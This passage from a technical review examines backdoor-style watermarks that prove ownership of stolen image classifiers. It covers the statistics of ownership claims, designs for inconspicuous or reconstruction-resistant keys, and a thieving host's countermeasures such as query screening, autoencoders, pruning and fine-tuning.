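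A 5% risk of error is also too high for an accusation, particularly if the owner checks many services. Among 1,000 innocent services, about 50 would exceed such a threshold, compared with about one at 99.9% confidence. An owner who gets a suspicious result can repeat the check with keys held back from the first one. If each check has a 0.1% chance of implicating an unrelated model, and the labels are random and independent, the chance that both do is one in a million.

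The bell curve is unreliable when matches are very rare. With 100 abstract-image keys on ImageNet, a single match gives a rate of 0.01, above the threshold of 0.007. An unmarked model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each key would get at least one match about 9.5% of the time, almost twice the intended 5%. The formula above is more accurate for keys with random labels.

Lee and colleagues found it hard to name one minimum match rate that proves ownership, so they report results for minimums from 10% to 80%. Of the 55 marked models they fine-tuned, 19 ended up with match rates below 10% and 36 with rates below 80%. Published match rates may also be on different scales. Lukas and colleagues rescale theirs so that the threshold is always 0.5, which turns a real match rate of 0.10 into 0.52 for white squares on CIFAR-10.

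### Why the AUC can stay high

Namba and Sakuma use a measure that doesn't depend on a particular threshold. They draw a random set of keys, send it to the marked model and to an unmarked one, and record both match rates. After 30 repetitions, they calculate the AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the probability that the marked model has the higher match rate, with ties counting as half.

The AUC depends only on which rate is higher, so both can be low. With 20 grey "test" keys on CIFAR-10, Namba and Sakuma still describe the AUC as high under query modification, although reconstruction leaves a match rate of only 0.069. Suppose the unmarked model never matches a key. The marked model then has the higher rate whenever it matches at least one of n keys, and they tie whenever it matches none. If each key matches with chance r, the AUC is

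AUC = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ÷ 2

With r at 0.069, this gives an AUC of 0.88 for 20 keys, 0.76 for 10 and 0.65 for 5. A rule that required 90% of the keys to match would almost never identify the same model. If the unmarked model matched one key in a hundred, the AUC for 20 keys would fall to about 0.82.

Measured AUCs also tend to fall as the owner sends fewer keys. With 20 pure-noise keys, Namba and Sakuma report an AUC of 1 in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and attack (pruning or query modification). The exception is query modification on CIFAR-100, where no keys survive reconstruction. The AUCs for pure-noise keys are lower with 10 and 5 keys. Their own label-changed keys still reach an AUC of 1 in almost all combinations with 10 keys. With 5 keys, the lowest AUC is about 0.85, for pruning on traffic signs.

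The owner can learn little from these AUCs about the risk of a false accusation, because each one compares the marked model with a single unmarked model. The 30 repetitions vary the keys but not the models. If the unmarked model happens never to match, a few matches from the marked model are enough for a high AUC, even if other unmarked models would match just as often.

An owner cannot always embed more keys. Namba and Sakuma used only 30 adversarial and 30 pure-noise keys because using more made the model less accurate on ordinary images. An owner should find out how many keys the model can hold, estimate r from detection and reconstruction tests on those keys, and measure q on unmarked models. For keys with separate random labels, the formula then gives the number of matches needed. With 30 keys, a match rate of 0.14 and a q of 0.01, the owner needs 4 matches for 99.9% confidence and has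 about a 61% chance of getting them. With 60 keys at the same rates, the owner needs 5 matches and has about a 93% chance of getting them.

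## Choosing keys that look like ordinary queries

A host can alter a key query only if it can distinguish that query from its customers' queries. Owners can therefore protect a watermark by choosing keys that resemble the images customers send. Namba and Sakuma proposed this in 2019, in the same paper as the attack. Later designs build on the idea but put the unusual part in different places: the label, a distortion too faint to see, an extra class, the slope of the model's error, or the arrangement of several ordinary images.

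### Training images with wrong labels

Namba and Sakuma make their label-changed keys by choosing 30 training images at random and giving each a random wrong label, such as "cat" for a dog. A detector that examines only the image should flag about 5% of these keys, the same share as for ordinary photographs. Detectors that also use the model's answer can find many more.

A model's learned responses to these keys are easy to erase. The model has to label one dog a cat while classifying thousands of similar dogs correctly, which it can do only by overfitting, or memorising the example instead of learning a pattern that covers it. In preliminary experiments, Namba and Sakuma found that pruning or fine-tuning destroyed such watermarks almost at once, though they give no figures. Fine-tuning trains the model on more correctly labelled dogs, and nothing in the host's data reinforces the exception.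 Pruning does the most damage when the exception depends on many small weights.

### Exponential weighting

To protect the memorised labels, Namba and Sakuma make the model's predictions depend mainly on its large weights, which pruning leaves in place. Each layer multiplies its weights by a factor before using them:

θ′ᵢ = θᵢ · exp(T·|θᵢ|) ÷ maxⱼ exp(T·|θⱼ|)

θᵢ is a stored weight, θ′ᵢ is the value that the layer computes with, and T sets the strength of the effect. The maximum is over all weights in the layer, so the largest weight keeps its full value and every other weight shrinks. They use T = 2 for all four datasets. In a layer whose largest weight is 1, the effect is as follows:

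| Stored weight | Factor | Weight used |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.017 |

The smallest of these weights had a tenth of the largest one's influence and now has about a sixtieth, so deleting it changes the output very little. Each weight's factor depends on how far it is below the largest weight. If the largest weight in a layer is only 0.2, all the factors lie between 0.67 and 1, and T = 2 has little effect.

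The owner first trains the model normally on ordinary images, then adds the weighting to every layer and continues training on the ordinary images and the keys together. Each batch of 100 ordinary images comes with 4 keys. On CIFAR-10, each key appears in this training about 60 times as often as each ordinary image. Marked models were within half a percentage point of the unmarked model's accuracy on MNIST and traffic signs, and slightly more accurate on both CIFAR datasets.

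With 20 keys, the AUC was 1 under both pruning and query modification on all four datasets, which none of the nine older key types achieved. The pruning that damaged the watermark most also lowered the host model's accuracy by 9.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.9 on CIFAR-100.

But the AUC can be high even when the match rate is low. Namba and Sakuma give no match rates for their own keys after an attack, but their lowest AUC was about 0.85, for 5 keys after pruning on traffic signs. If the unmarked model never matched a key, that AUC corresponds to a match rate of roughly 0.21. With 20 keys, the same match rate gives an AUC of 0.996, which looks like 1 on a graph. Pruning may therefore have stopped the marked model from matching nearly four-fifths of the keys on that dataset, and an owner who required a match rate close to 1 would have lost the claim.

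In later, harsher tests, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned models marked with label-changed keys, and the match rate fell to between 0% and 6%. Even 6% is rarely enough to show ownership. An unmarked CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about 8.7% of ordinary images, and about one in nine of those errors would be the assigned label, so it would match roughly 1% of the keys by chance. With 30 keys, the owner needs at least 4 matches for 99.9% confidence. At a match rate of 6%, the chance of getting that many is about 10%.

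Aramoon and colleagues also tested exponential weighting against pruning followed by fine-tuning. They pruned each model at ten rates from 0% to 90%, fine-tuned it for up to ten epochs, and recorded the lowest match rate among the versions that stayed reasonably accurate. They did this for CIFAR-10, house numbers and faces from YouTube videos, varying how much data the host held. Exponential weighting was not consistently robust across the three tasks. They describe its keys as random images with random labels, though, so they may not have used unaltered training images.

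A host could also undo part of the protection. The factors are fixed once training ends, so the host can calculate the weights each layer uses, store them in an ordinary network and fine-tune that. In the owner's version, the weighting also shrinks the gradients of small weights, so they change slowly during training. The ordinary network has no such weighting, so its small weights can change faster.

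### A logo hidden in a photograph

Li and Zhang (2019), in *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, hide the owner's logo in an ordinary photograph so that a person can't see the change. They call this a blind watermark. A small neural network, the encoder, combines a training image with the logo to produce a slightly altered image. The classifier learns to assign a random label to the altered image and the correct label to the original.

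The encoder has to keep the alteration small while leaving enough of it for the classifier to recognise. Its training minimises a sum of four terms:

L = α·(x − x′)² + β·(1 − SSIM(x, x′))² − γ·ln D(x′) − δ·ln p(t | x′)

Here x is the photograph, x′ is the altered image and t is the assigned label. The first term is the pixel error. The second uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns instead of single pixels and equals 1 for identical images. D(x′) is the probability that x′ is an original, as estimated by a discriminator, a separate network trained to tell altered images from originals. The last term favors images that the classifier already tends to label t. The weights α, β, γ and δ are 3, 5, 0.1 and 0.01. The encoder, discriminator and classifier train in turn, so the encoder learns to produce images that pass as originals even as the discriminator improves.

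Li and Zhang watermarked 15 models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 1% of the training images to make keys. The watermarked models matched more than 90% of the keys. Unmarked models matched between 9% and 13%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The watermark lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point.

The concealment test uses a well-informed host that holds 10% of the training images, makes an equal number of keys with the owner's published method, and trains a classifier to tell the keys from the images. The table gives each classifier's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

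| Detector | Older key types | Hidden logo |
|---|---|---|
| Small three-layer network | above 0.94 | 0.5 |
| Features taken from a ResNet-18 classifier | 0.98 | 0.65 |

At an AUC of 0.65, the host can't reliably identify a key from a single query. If the suspicion scores for keys and ordinary images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images would catch about 14% of the keys, compared with about 90% at an AUC of 0.98. If the host instead averaged the scores over 20 queries from one account, it would flag an account sending only keys about 79% of the time at the same 5% false-positive rate, provided that honest customers' queries are independent of each other.

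Comparing the model's predictions before and after reconstruction, which these detectors don't do, could be a more serious threat. An autoencoder would probably remove a distortion this faint, and the resulting change in the model's prediction would expose the key, as it did with grey hearts on CIFAR-10. A smaller distortion is harder to detect by examining the image but probably easier to erase, so some later designs train the model to recognise a trigger even after reconstruction.

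Fine-tuning damaged the watermark less. Li and Zhang fine-tuned five CIFAR-10 models for 100 epochs on 80% of the test images, and match rates ended between 84.75% and 95.5%. The watermark is probably sturdier than one made of 30 separate exceptions because the model learns the hidden logo's effect across many images.

A hidden logo is also harder for a thief to copy. A thief who hosts the model and intercepts a few keys stamped with a visible word can stamp the word on new photographs, show that the model reacts to them, and claim the watermark. In Li and Zhang's test, new images with such a stamp got the assigned label more than 91% of the time. The encoder's distortions differ from image to image, so the thief can't cut one out and paste it onto another image. To test whether a thief could build a working encoder, Li and Zhang repeated the procedure five times with different random starting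 points. Each encoder's keys worked best on the model trained alongside it, but in one case they still worked 68% of the time on another model. The owner therefore can't rely on the random starting point alone to prevent forgery.

### An extra class

Sun, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting the Intellectual Properties of Deep Neural Networks with an Additional Class*, designed their watermark to withstand query modification. The owner adds an eleventh class to a ten-class model and trains it on 100 clean images from another dataset. These images serve as the keys, and they have no stamp or added noise for an autoencoder to remove. The keys for a CIFAR-10 classifier are photographs of apples from CIFAR-100, and those for a Fashion-MNIST clothing classifier are handwritten zeros.

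Each key also contains a hidden string that identifies one licensed customer, such as "user fp7". The owner writes it into the lowest bit of the pixel values, which changes each value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The mean squared error between the original image and the key is 0.015 on CIFAR-10, compared with 204 for a logo. The ownership check doesn't use the string, since the model responds to the apple.

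Sun and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 10% of the training data and passed every key through it.

| Key type | Clothing, before / after | CIFAR-10, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100% / 100% | 100% / 85% |
| Logo | 69% / 11% | 100% / 15% |
| Added noise | 25% / 14% | 99% / 16% |
| Adversarial example | 88% / 91% | 51% / 35% |

The clothing classifier is a LeNet-5, a small early network, and the CIFAR-10 classifier is a larger VGG-16. Sun and colleagues say the drop to 85% occurred because an autoencoder trained on too few colour images rebuilt some apples badly. They report no detection rates, but the owner would see a match rate of at least 0.85 on CIFAR-10 even if this host flagged every key.

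The comparison with older keys is less convincing. Several of them matched poorly before the attack, whereas every key type in Namba and Sakuma's experiments began at 100%. A noise watermark that matches only 25% of the time on an untouched model was badly embedded, so its fall to 14% is little evidence of what reconstruction does.

The extra class also survived changes to the weights. After 30 epochs of fine-tuning, both models still matched every key. With fewer than 60% of the weights pruned, the match rate stayed above 91% for the clothing model and above 99% for the CIFAR-10 model. Adding the watermark did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

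A host that holds the weights has a much simpler attack than any of these. An eleventh output is conspicuous in a model for ten kinds of object, and the host can ignore it and return the most likely of the other ten classes. No key would then match, and customers would notice nothing. The host could also treat every query that the model assigns to the eleventh class as a key, which would catch almost every key and flag hardly any ordinary queries. Neither attack requires fine-tuning, which Sun and colleagues argue can't remove the extra class.

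When keys are used to identify customers, each licensed customer receives one key image and submits it to gain access to the model. A customer who later steals the model therefore already knows that apples trigger the watermark. Sun and colleagues leave attacks by several cooperating customers to future work.

### Reading the watermark from gradients

GradSigns, a scheme by Aramoon and colleagues, uses unmodified training images with correct labels, and the model classifies them as any good model would. The watermark is in how the model's error changes when the owner adjusts individual pixel values.

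The owner first draws a random string of bits, such as 64 zeros and ones, and picks a few hundred positions in the image. For each bit, the owner also draws a list of random numbers between −1 and 1, with one number for each position. During training, an extra term pushes the model's average gradients G at those positions towards values that reproduce the string:

bit j = 1 if Σᵢ Kⱼᵢ·Gᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

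Gᵢ is the average slope of the model's error at position i over images of one chosen class, and Kⱼᵢ is the secret number for bit j and position i. Many different boundaries between classes give nearly the same accuracy, and the extra term selects one that also stores the string. On CIFAR-10, the marked models reached 90.1% to 90.5% accuracy, compared with a published 91.2% for an unmarked model of the same design.

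The owner can estimate the gradient from the probabilities the API returns, even though the API doesn't return the gradient itself. The error on an image is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Suppose p is 0.90000 for a photograph of an airplane. The owner raises one pixel value by 0.0001 and resubmits the image, and p falls to 0.89999. The error has risen by about 0.000011, so the slope at that position is about 0.11. The owner repeats this for every chosen position and averages the results over several images.

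This takes far more queries than sending keys. With 384 positions and 50 images, reading 64 bits from a CIFAR-10 model requires 50 × 385 = 19,250 queries. A house-number model requires 25,650, and a face model requires 2,580. Aramoon and colleagues mention more efficient ways to estimate gradients but give query counts for this one. The check is also impossible if the service returns only the class name.

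They argue, without testing it, that query modification can't apply because the images are ordinary and correctly labeled. This argument is sound for a host that judges each query by itself. Changing one pixel value by 0.0001 has no visible effect on the reconstruction loss, and a change of 0.1 would typically shift it by far less than the difference in loss between two ordinary photographs. The host would still flag up to about a tenth of the images by accident, along with all their near-copies, but the owner averages over 50 images and can tolerate some bad estimates.

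The argument fails if the host compares queries. No ordinary customer sends 385 copies of a photograph, each differing in one value. The host could recognise near-copies and give all of them the answer it gave to the first. Every estimated slope would be zero and the string unreadable, while honest customers would be almost unaffected. Spreading the queries over several accounts wouldn't help if the host compares images across accounts.

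Aramoon and colleagues tested other ways of disturbing the estimates. When the host rounded its probabilities, even to one decimal place, the owner could still recover the string by changing the pixels in larger steps. Adding noise to the images prevented recovery only when it also badly damaged the service's accuracy. Random changes to the reported probabilities failed too. GradSigns was the only scheme in their comparison that survived pruning and fine-tuning on all three tasks. After they fine-tuned the models on adversarial examples, at most 5 of the 64 bits were wrong.

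### Keys assembled from ordinary images

The keys in *DeepTracer*, published in November 2025, combine four ordinary images. The owner shrinks images of an airplane, a cat, a horse and a truck to a quarter of their size, arranges them in a square, and trains the model to label the result a frog. This design is mainly meant to make the watermark carry over to a copy that a thief builds by querying the model, but it is also relevant to screening because everything in the key comes from the model's own task.

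*DeepTracer* reports that abstract-image keys activate different neurons from ordinary images. A thief's copy, trained on the model's answers to ordinary images, doesn't need to reproduce the neurons that only the keys activate, so it loses the watermark. *DeepTracer*'s new keys activate almost the same neurons as ordinary images.

The procedure strengthens this overlap at each step:

1. The owner sorts the classes into four clusters by how similar they look to an unmarked model, and takes the class nearest the centre of each cluster. The four source classes then cover most of the task's variety.
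2. The keys all get the label that the unmarked model considers least likely for them.
3. During training, an extra loss term pulls images with the same label together in the model's output and pushes those with different labels apart. This ties the keys to real frogs.
4. The owner simulates a theft and keeps only those keys that get the assigned label from both the marked model and the simulated copy, but not from the unmarked model. Of these, the owner saves the 2,000 on which the copy is most confident.

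The marked models matched all the saved keys. Their accuracy fell by less than one point on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100 and rose slightly on CIFAR-10. On 224×224-pixel ImageNet images, three types of classifier also matched every key and lost between 0.5 and 1.8 points of accuracy. When a thief rebuilt a CIFAR-10 model using only the labels it output, the copy matched 75% of these keys, compared with 25% for a copy of a model with abstract-image keys and 8% for a copy of one with logo keys.

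Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest flagged at most 38% of the keys, but their thresholds were strict enough that they wrongly flagged less than 1% of ordinary images. The last column of the table gives estimates of the share of keys they would catch if they wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images, the rate Namba and Sakuma's host accepts. The estimates assume the scores for keys and ordinary images follow bell curves with the same spread.

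| Dataset and detector | Ordinary images flagged | Keys flagged | Keys flagged if the host accepts 5% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, Local Outlier Factor | 0.20% | 37% | about 82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Isolation Forest | 0.24% | 6.6% | about 37% |
| CIFAR-10, Local Outlier Factor | 0.30% | 17% | about 56% |
| CIFAR-10, Isolation Forest | 0.83% | 0.02% | below 1% |
| CIFAR-100, Local Outlier Factor | 0.60% | 16% | about 45% |
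| CIFAR-100, Isolation Forest | 0.64% | 0.01% | below 1% |

The estimates are rough, because they extrapolate from the extreme end of each distribution. They still suggest that Local Outlier Factor would be a useful detector for a host willing to accept more false flags. If every flagged key failed, the match rate on Fashion-MNIST would be about 0.18, just under the 0.20 that *DeepTracer* requires for a claim. Isolation Forest, by contrast, scores the keys as more normal than ordinary photographs on the CIFAR datasets.

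Reconstruction loss might do better than either of them, because four shrunken pictures contain more fine detail than one full-sized picture and are probably harder to rebuild. A host that knows the published method wouldn't need an autoencoder. Every key has a horizontal and a vertical seam through the middle, where unrelated pictures meet, and a few lines of code could check both for a sudden change in colour. Very few genuine photographs have edges along both lines. *DeepTracer* includes four attacks by a thief who knows something about the keys, but in all of them the thief fine-tunes the model or tries to guess the source classes instead of screening queries for the pattern.

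Blurring every query never lowered the match rate below 71%, and adding noise to every query never lowered it below 64%. Heavily cropping every query pushed the match rate below 20% but also ruined the service's accuracy. That loss of accuracy would be less of a deterrent to a host that cropped only the images with seams, since nearly all its customers would still get normal answers.

The watermark is hard to erase from the original weights. The most damaging form of fine-tuning, in which the host reset the last layer and retrained the whole network, left a match rate of 57% on CIFAR-100. Pruning removed the watermark only at rates of 90% or more, by which point the models were useless. Knowing the design helps the thief here as well. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 model, fine-tuning with four-part images and random labels reduced the match rate to just over 40%. When the thief also knew the four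 source classes, the rate fell to 27%.

### What owners trade for inconspicuous keys

Unusual answers are good evidence of ownership, but the host can also look for answers that a model without the watermark would not give. With label-changed keys, a few matches are enough for a claim, but the wrong labels can expose the keys. Le Merrer and colleagues assign correct labels, which avoids the mismatch between a query and its label but requires a much higher threshold of matches.

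Ordinary-looking keys are especially weak against a host that steals several models and lets them vote. An abstract image's assigned label sometimes wins through a tie, but nearly all the models without the owner's watermark will classify a clear photograph of a dog as "dog" and outvote the assigned label. Suppose the host has three CIFAR-10 models, and the two without the owner's watermark are each right 91.3% of the time, with independent errors. The assigned label then wins about 7% of the votes. Hitaj and Mancini measured 34% for abstract images and three models on MNIST.

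GradSigns partly avoids the conflict by spreading its evidence over thousands of answers, none of which is odd by itself. Its drawbacks are the number of queries and the near-copies among them. The risk of a false claim against an innocent model is easy to calculate, because the owner draws the bit string at random and an unrelated model has an even chance of matching each bit. Aramoon and colleagues require 44 correct bits out of 64, which limits this risk to 0.3%. The owner would need 45 to reach the 99.9% confidence used by Darvish Rouhani and colleagues.

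The risk is harder to calculate for *DeepTracer*, because all its keys have the same label and a model that gets one wrong in the right way may do so with many others. Unmarked models matched none of the final keys in the main tests, but the owner had already discarded every key that an unmarked model matched. Tests on separately trained CIFAR-10 models are more informative:

| Innocent model | Match rate |
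|---|---|
| Trained normally on CIFAR-10 | 0.06% |
| Trained on similar photographs from another source | 0.87% |
| Trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another | 4.5% |
| Carrying a similar four-image watermark with other classes and another label | 7.6% |

All of these are well below the 20% threshold, and repeating the training with different random starting points produced similar results. The match rate rises when honest developers train on composite images, so the threshold could become unsafe if a new training method that uses such images became popular. An owner would have to repeat the measurement as training methods change.

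Keys that resemble ordinary images also tend to be easier to erase by fine-tuning, because the host's data contradict their labels. The owner can counter this by making the model more confident in the wrong labels. The margin-based watermark, which *DeepTracer* includes in its comparison, relabels a few training images at random and then moves them as far as possible from the model's decision boundaries. On CIFAR-10, the marked model was more accurate than the unmarked one, but on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 41.2%, probably because a hundred classes leave much less room around each image.

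*Class-Feature Watermarks* (2026) instead takes its keys from outside the task's domain to make the watermark harder to remove, because the host's own images are then less likely to contradict what the model has learned about the keys. Distance from the domain alone doesn't guarantee that a watermark will survive, since pruning removed almost all of the handwritten digits that Namba and Sakuma used as keys for CIFAR-10. Out-of-domain keys also give a host that screens queries a difference to look for, so the owner would need to run the same detection and reconstruction tests as for older out-of-distribution keys.

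## Designing keys that survive reconstruction

An owner who can't hide a key from the host's screening can try to design one that still gets its assigned label from the model after the host notices it and passes it through an autoencoder. Li and Wang (2021), in *Persistent Watermark for Image Classification Neural Networks by Penetrating the Autoencoder*, designed what they believe were the first such keys and called them penetrative triggers. Each one is an ordinary image with a stamp that the owner has optimised to come through an autoencoder intact.

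### Shadow autoencoders

The owner can't optimise a stamp against the host's autoencoder because its weights are hidden. Instead, the owner trains several shadow autoencoders on ordinary images for the same task and optimises the stamp against those. Li and Wang expect a stamp that survives all of them to survive the host's as well, since autoencoders trained on similar images should affect a stamp similarly.

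The owner starts with a pattern P that encodes a secret identity key. A block cipher (a standard encryption routine) uses the same key to choose the training images that will carry the stamp. The owner then adjusts the pixels of a stamp T to minimise

L(T) = (1 ÷ JK) · Σⱼ Σₖ ‖AEₖ(xⱼ + T) − T‖₂² + λ · ‖T − P‖₂²

where xⱼ is one of J carrier images and AEₖ is one of K shadow autoencoders. The double sum makes the stamp persist. It is small when every shadow autoencoder, given a stamped image, returns something close to the stamp. The λ term keeps the stamp close to the owner's pattern, so that it still identifies the owner.

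Li and Wang set λ to 0.02, which lets the stamp differ a lot from the pattern P. Changing 100 pixels by 0.5 each adds 25 to the squared distance from P but only 0.5 to the loss. The change lowers the total loss if it reduces the squared error between the stamp and the autoencoders' outputs by more than 0.5 on average, which is the error from two pixels that are each off by 0.5.

Once the stamp is ready, the owner replaces the carriers in the training set with their stamped versions, gives them the assigned label and trains the classifier as usual.

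### Match rates with the autoencoder in place

Li and Wang tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a ResNet-18 classifier. They made two stamps, assigned them the labels 0 and 7, and put each on 30 images. The 60 keys made up 0.1% of the training set. Li and Wang trained the shadow autoencoders on 40,000 training images and the host's autoencoder on the other 20,000. The host passed every query through its autoencoder before classifying it.

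| Key type | MNIST, before / after | Fashion-MNIST, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.98 / 0.21 | 1.00 / 0.19 |
| Ordinary stamp | 0.98 / 0.13 | 0.98 / 0.15 |
| Image from outside the training set | 1.00 / 0.12 | 1.00 / 0.11 |
| Wonder Filter, an earlier watermark | 1.00 / 0.11 | 1.00 / 0.11 |
| Penetrative stamp, eight shadow autoencoders | 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.89 |

The match rate for the older keys fell close to 0.10, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. About 56 of the 60 penetrative keys still matched on MNIST, and about 53 on Fashion-MNIST.

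The number of shadow autoencoders makes a large difference at first:

| Shadow autoencoders | Match rate, MNIST | Match rate, Fashion-MNIST | Minutes per stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.37 | about 5 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 11 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 14 |

The times are for one RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card from 2018. One stamp serves 30 keys, so optimising both stamps with eight shadow autoencoders takes less than half an hour, plus the time to train the autoencoders. On MNIST, going from four autoencoders to eight gains only one percentage point.

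### How closely the shadows resembled the host

The host's autoencoder was not trained on any of the shadows' training images, which makes the test fairer. But it had the same design of eight fully connected layers and the same training objective, and its training images came from the same dataset. Li and Wang did not test a host autoencoder with a different design.

Whether a key survives depends on the autoencoder. On MNIST, nearly all the word stamps and unrelated images survived Namba and Sakuma's autoencoder, but Li and Wang's reduced the match rates of similar keys to 13% and 12%. Namba and Sakuma's network is convolutional and hardly has to compress a digit, so it probably discards less. A host with only 600 digits, as Namba and Sakuma assume, might also train a cruder autoencoder than a host with 20,000, and that autoencoder might blur the stamp away.

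An owner can prepare for this by using shadow models that differ in design, compression and amount of training data. To test how well the stamp transfers, the owner can leave one design out of the optimisation and use it as the host.

A host that knows the published method could optimise its own stamps, add them to ordinary images, and train its autoencoder to return the images without the stamps. Li and Wang's host does not adapt in this way.

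### Whether the host would flag the key

Because the host reconstructs every query in this experiment, the results don't show whether a penetrative key would look suspicious. Li and Wang give no reconstruction losses, but their objective implies that the losses could be very high. If the optimisation succeeds, the autoencoder turns x + T into something close to T. The difference between the key and its reconstruction is then roughly the carrier image itself:

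loss(x + T) = ‖x + T − AE(x + T)‖₂² ≈ ‖x + T − T‖₂² = ‖x‖₂²

With pixel values from 0 to 1, the average squared norm of an MNIST digit is about 88. A digit that the autoencoder rebuilds with an error of 0.1 in every pixel has a loss of about 8. The key's loss would be about 11 times as large, so almost any threshold would catch it.

The autoencoder won't return the stamp perfectly, so the estimate needs a margin. If d is the distance between AE(x + T) and T, the triangle inequality gives

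loss(x + T) ≥ (‖x‖₂ − d)², provided that d is smaller than ‖x‖₂

If a digit has a squared norm of 88 and the output's squared distance from the stamp is 9, the loss is at least 41, which is still five times the ordinary digit's loss. The bound becomes useless as d approaches ‖x‖₂, and Li and Wang don't report how small d became.

Another part of their argument points the opposite way. To explain why shadow autoencoders are good stand-ins, they approximate an autoencoder's response to a small stamp as

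AE(x + T) ≈ x + G·T

Here G is the matrix of slopes that describes how each output pixel responds to each input pixel. They argue that G is close to the identity matrix, because an autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. The output would then be about x + T, which is the key, and the loss would be close to zero.

This explanation must be incomplete. If G were the identity, ordinary stamps would survive too, but only 13% of the ordinary stamped keys matched on MNIST. The double sum in the objective would also stay near ‖x‖₂² whatever the stamp looked like, so the optimiser would have nothing to improve. An autoencoder that compresses an image to fewer numbers than the image has pixels must ignore some changes to its input, and those are the changes the owner has to worry about.

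Li and Wang also report that the mean squared loss on the shadows' gradients was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which seems to mean the autoencoders respond to small changes almost identically. If they were that similar, two shadows should have worked nearly as well as four, but using four doubled the match rate on MNIST.

The loss of a real penetrative key therefore lies somewhere between the two predictions, and the only way to find out where is to measure it. The owner can do this easily with an autoencoder that was not used in the optimisation.

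Comparing the model's predictions before and after reconstruction should work less well for the host, because most of these keys get the same label both times. The comparison could still catch some on MNIST, where the threshold for this test is very low.

### What happens if the host returns random labels

A stamp that survives reconstruction protects the owner only from a host that reconstructs flagged queries before answering them. With such a host, Li and Wang's test is the worst case for the owner, because any key the host doesn't flag reaches the model unaltered. The table applies their MNIST result to hosts that flag different shares of the keys.

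| Share of keys flagged | Match rate if the host reconstructs them | Match rate if the host returns random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.10 |

If the host flags every key and answers at random, the owner sees the same match rate as from an unrelated model, so the optimisation achieves nothing. Li and Wang did not test random labels or refusals. Both reduce accuracy or customer goodwill more than reconstruction does, but if the keys' losses were five or ten times the normal level, the host could set a very high threshold and inconvenience few customers.

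The owner could try to avoid detection by replacing ‖AEₖ(xⱼ + T) − T‖₂² in the objective with ‖AEₖ(xⱼ + T) − (xⱼ + T)‖₂². This new term is the reconstruction loss of the stamped image, so minimizing it would favor stamps that the autoencoder reproduces together with the carrier. Such stamps may well exist, since Bouman and Heskes found odd images that a particular autoencoder rebuilds almost perfectly. Whether they would transfer to an autoencoder the owner has never seen is an open question.

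### Two stamps are weak evidence

Li and Wang calculate that, on MNIST, an impostor guessing at random has a probability of at most 4.7 × 10⁻²¹ of matching as many keys as the owner. The calculation treats the 60 keys as independent, but they share only two stamps and two labels. If a stamp dominates the image, an unmarked model may give all 30 keys that carry it the same label. If this happens with both stamps, the chance that both labels match the assigned ones is about 1 in 100.

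They report no match rates for unmarked models, so the true risk could be anywhere between these figures. Using more stamps would reduce the risk. If there were ten, each with its own random label, an unmarked model that gave one answer per stamp would match six or more about 0.015% of the time. Optimising ten stamps would take a little over two hours at the reported speed. However, nobody has shown that a model can learn that many without losing accuracy.

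A stamp that survives filtering also worsens the security problem that Zhu and colleagues found in earlier watermarks. Anyone who learned such a stamp could make the model output "7", and an autoencoder that the owner installed to clean incoming images would probably fail to remove it.

### Training the model on transformed keys

Instead of optimising the key, the owner can train the model to recognise keys that a host has already altered. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ComMark*, do this with keys that also look ordinary. They divide a training image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, convert each block into frequencies, and round each frequency's strength F to a multiple of a step size Q:

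F′ = round(F ÷ Q) · Q

This is how JPEG compression discards detail. At their quality setting of 90, Q is about 3 for the coarsest brightness pattern in a block and about 20 for the finest. A strength of 7 becomes 6.4 in the coarsest pattern and 0 in the finest. The model learns to give every image processed this way the same target label.

In each training round, they also put half the images, both ordinary ones and keys, through one of ten simulated attacks, including cropping, rotation, blur, noise and two other compression formats, JPEG2000 and WEBP. Altered keys keep the target label, and altered ordinary images keep their correct labels. The table gives match rates without and with this training for the three attacks that did the most damage on CIFAR-10. VGGFace contains photographs of faces.

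| Attack (without / with) | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | VGGFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEBP compression | 88.4% / 99.0% | 55.8% / 88.6% | 58.3% / 93.4% | 69.1% / 92.7% |
| JPEG2000 compression | 95.8% / 97.8% | 82.6% / 95.3% | 97.3% / 98.5% | 78.5% / 94.5% |
| Blur | 97.9% / 99.4% | 83.2% / 98.8% | 89.0% / 99.8% | 99.4% / 99.7% |

The watermarked models lost between 0.6 and 1.7 points of accuracy on ordinary images.

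None of the ten attacks is an autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, a key differs from its original by a squared distance of about 0.16, a small fraction of an ordinary photograph's reconstruction loss. A reconstruction-loss detector would therefore have almost no signal to detect, but an autoencoder might erase the trace the model has to recognise. Blur, too, changes an image by much more than the trace does, yet it barely affects the match rate, so an autoencoder's effect is hard to predict without a test.

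Two anomaly detectors, Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest, flagged none of these keys, but on CIFAR-10 they flagged 10% and 13% of ordinary images. They would flag keys indistinguishable from ordinary images at the same rates, and they nearly did so for unaltered training images with wrong labels. The compressed keys apparently look more normal to the detectors than ordinary images do, and a host could search for that too.

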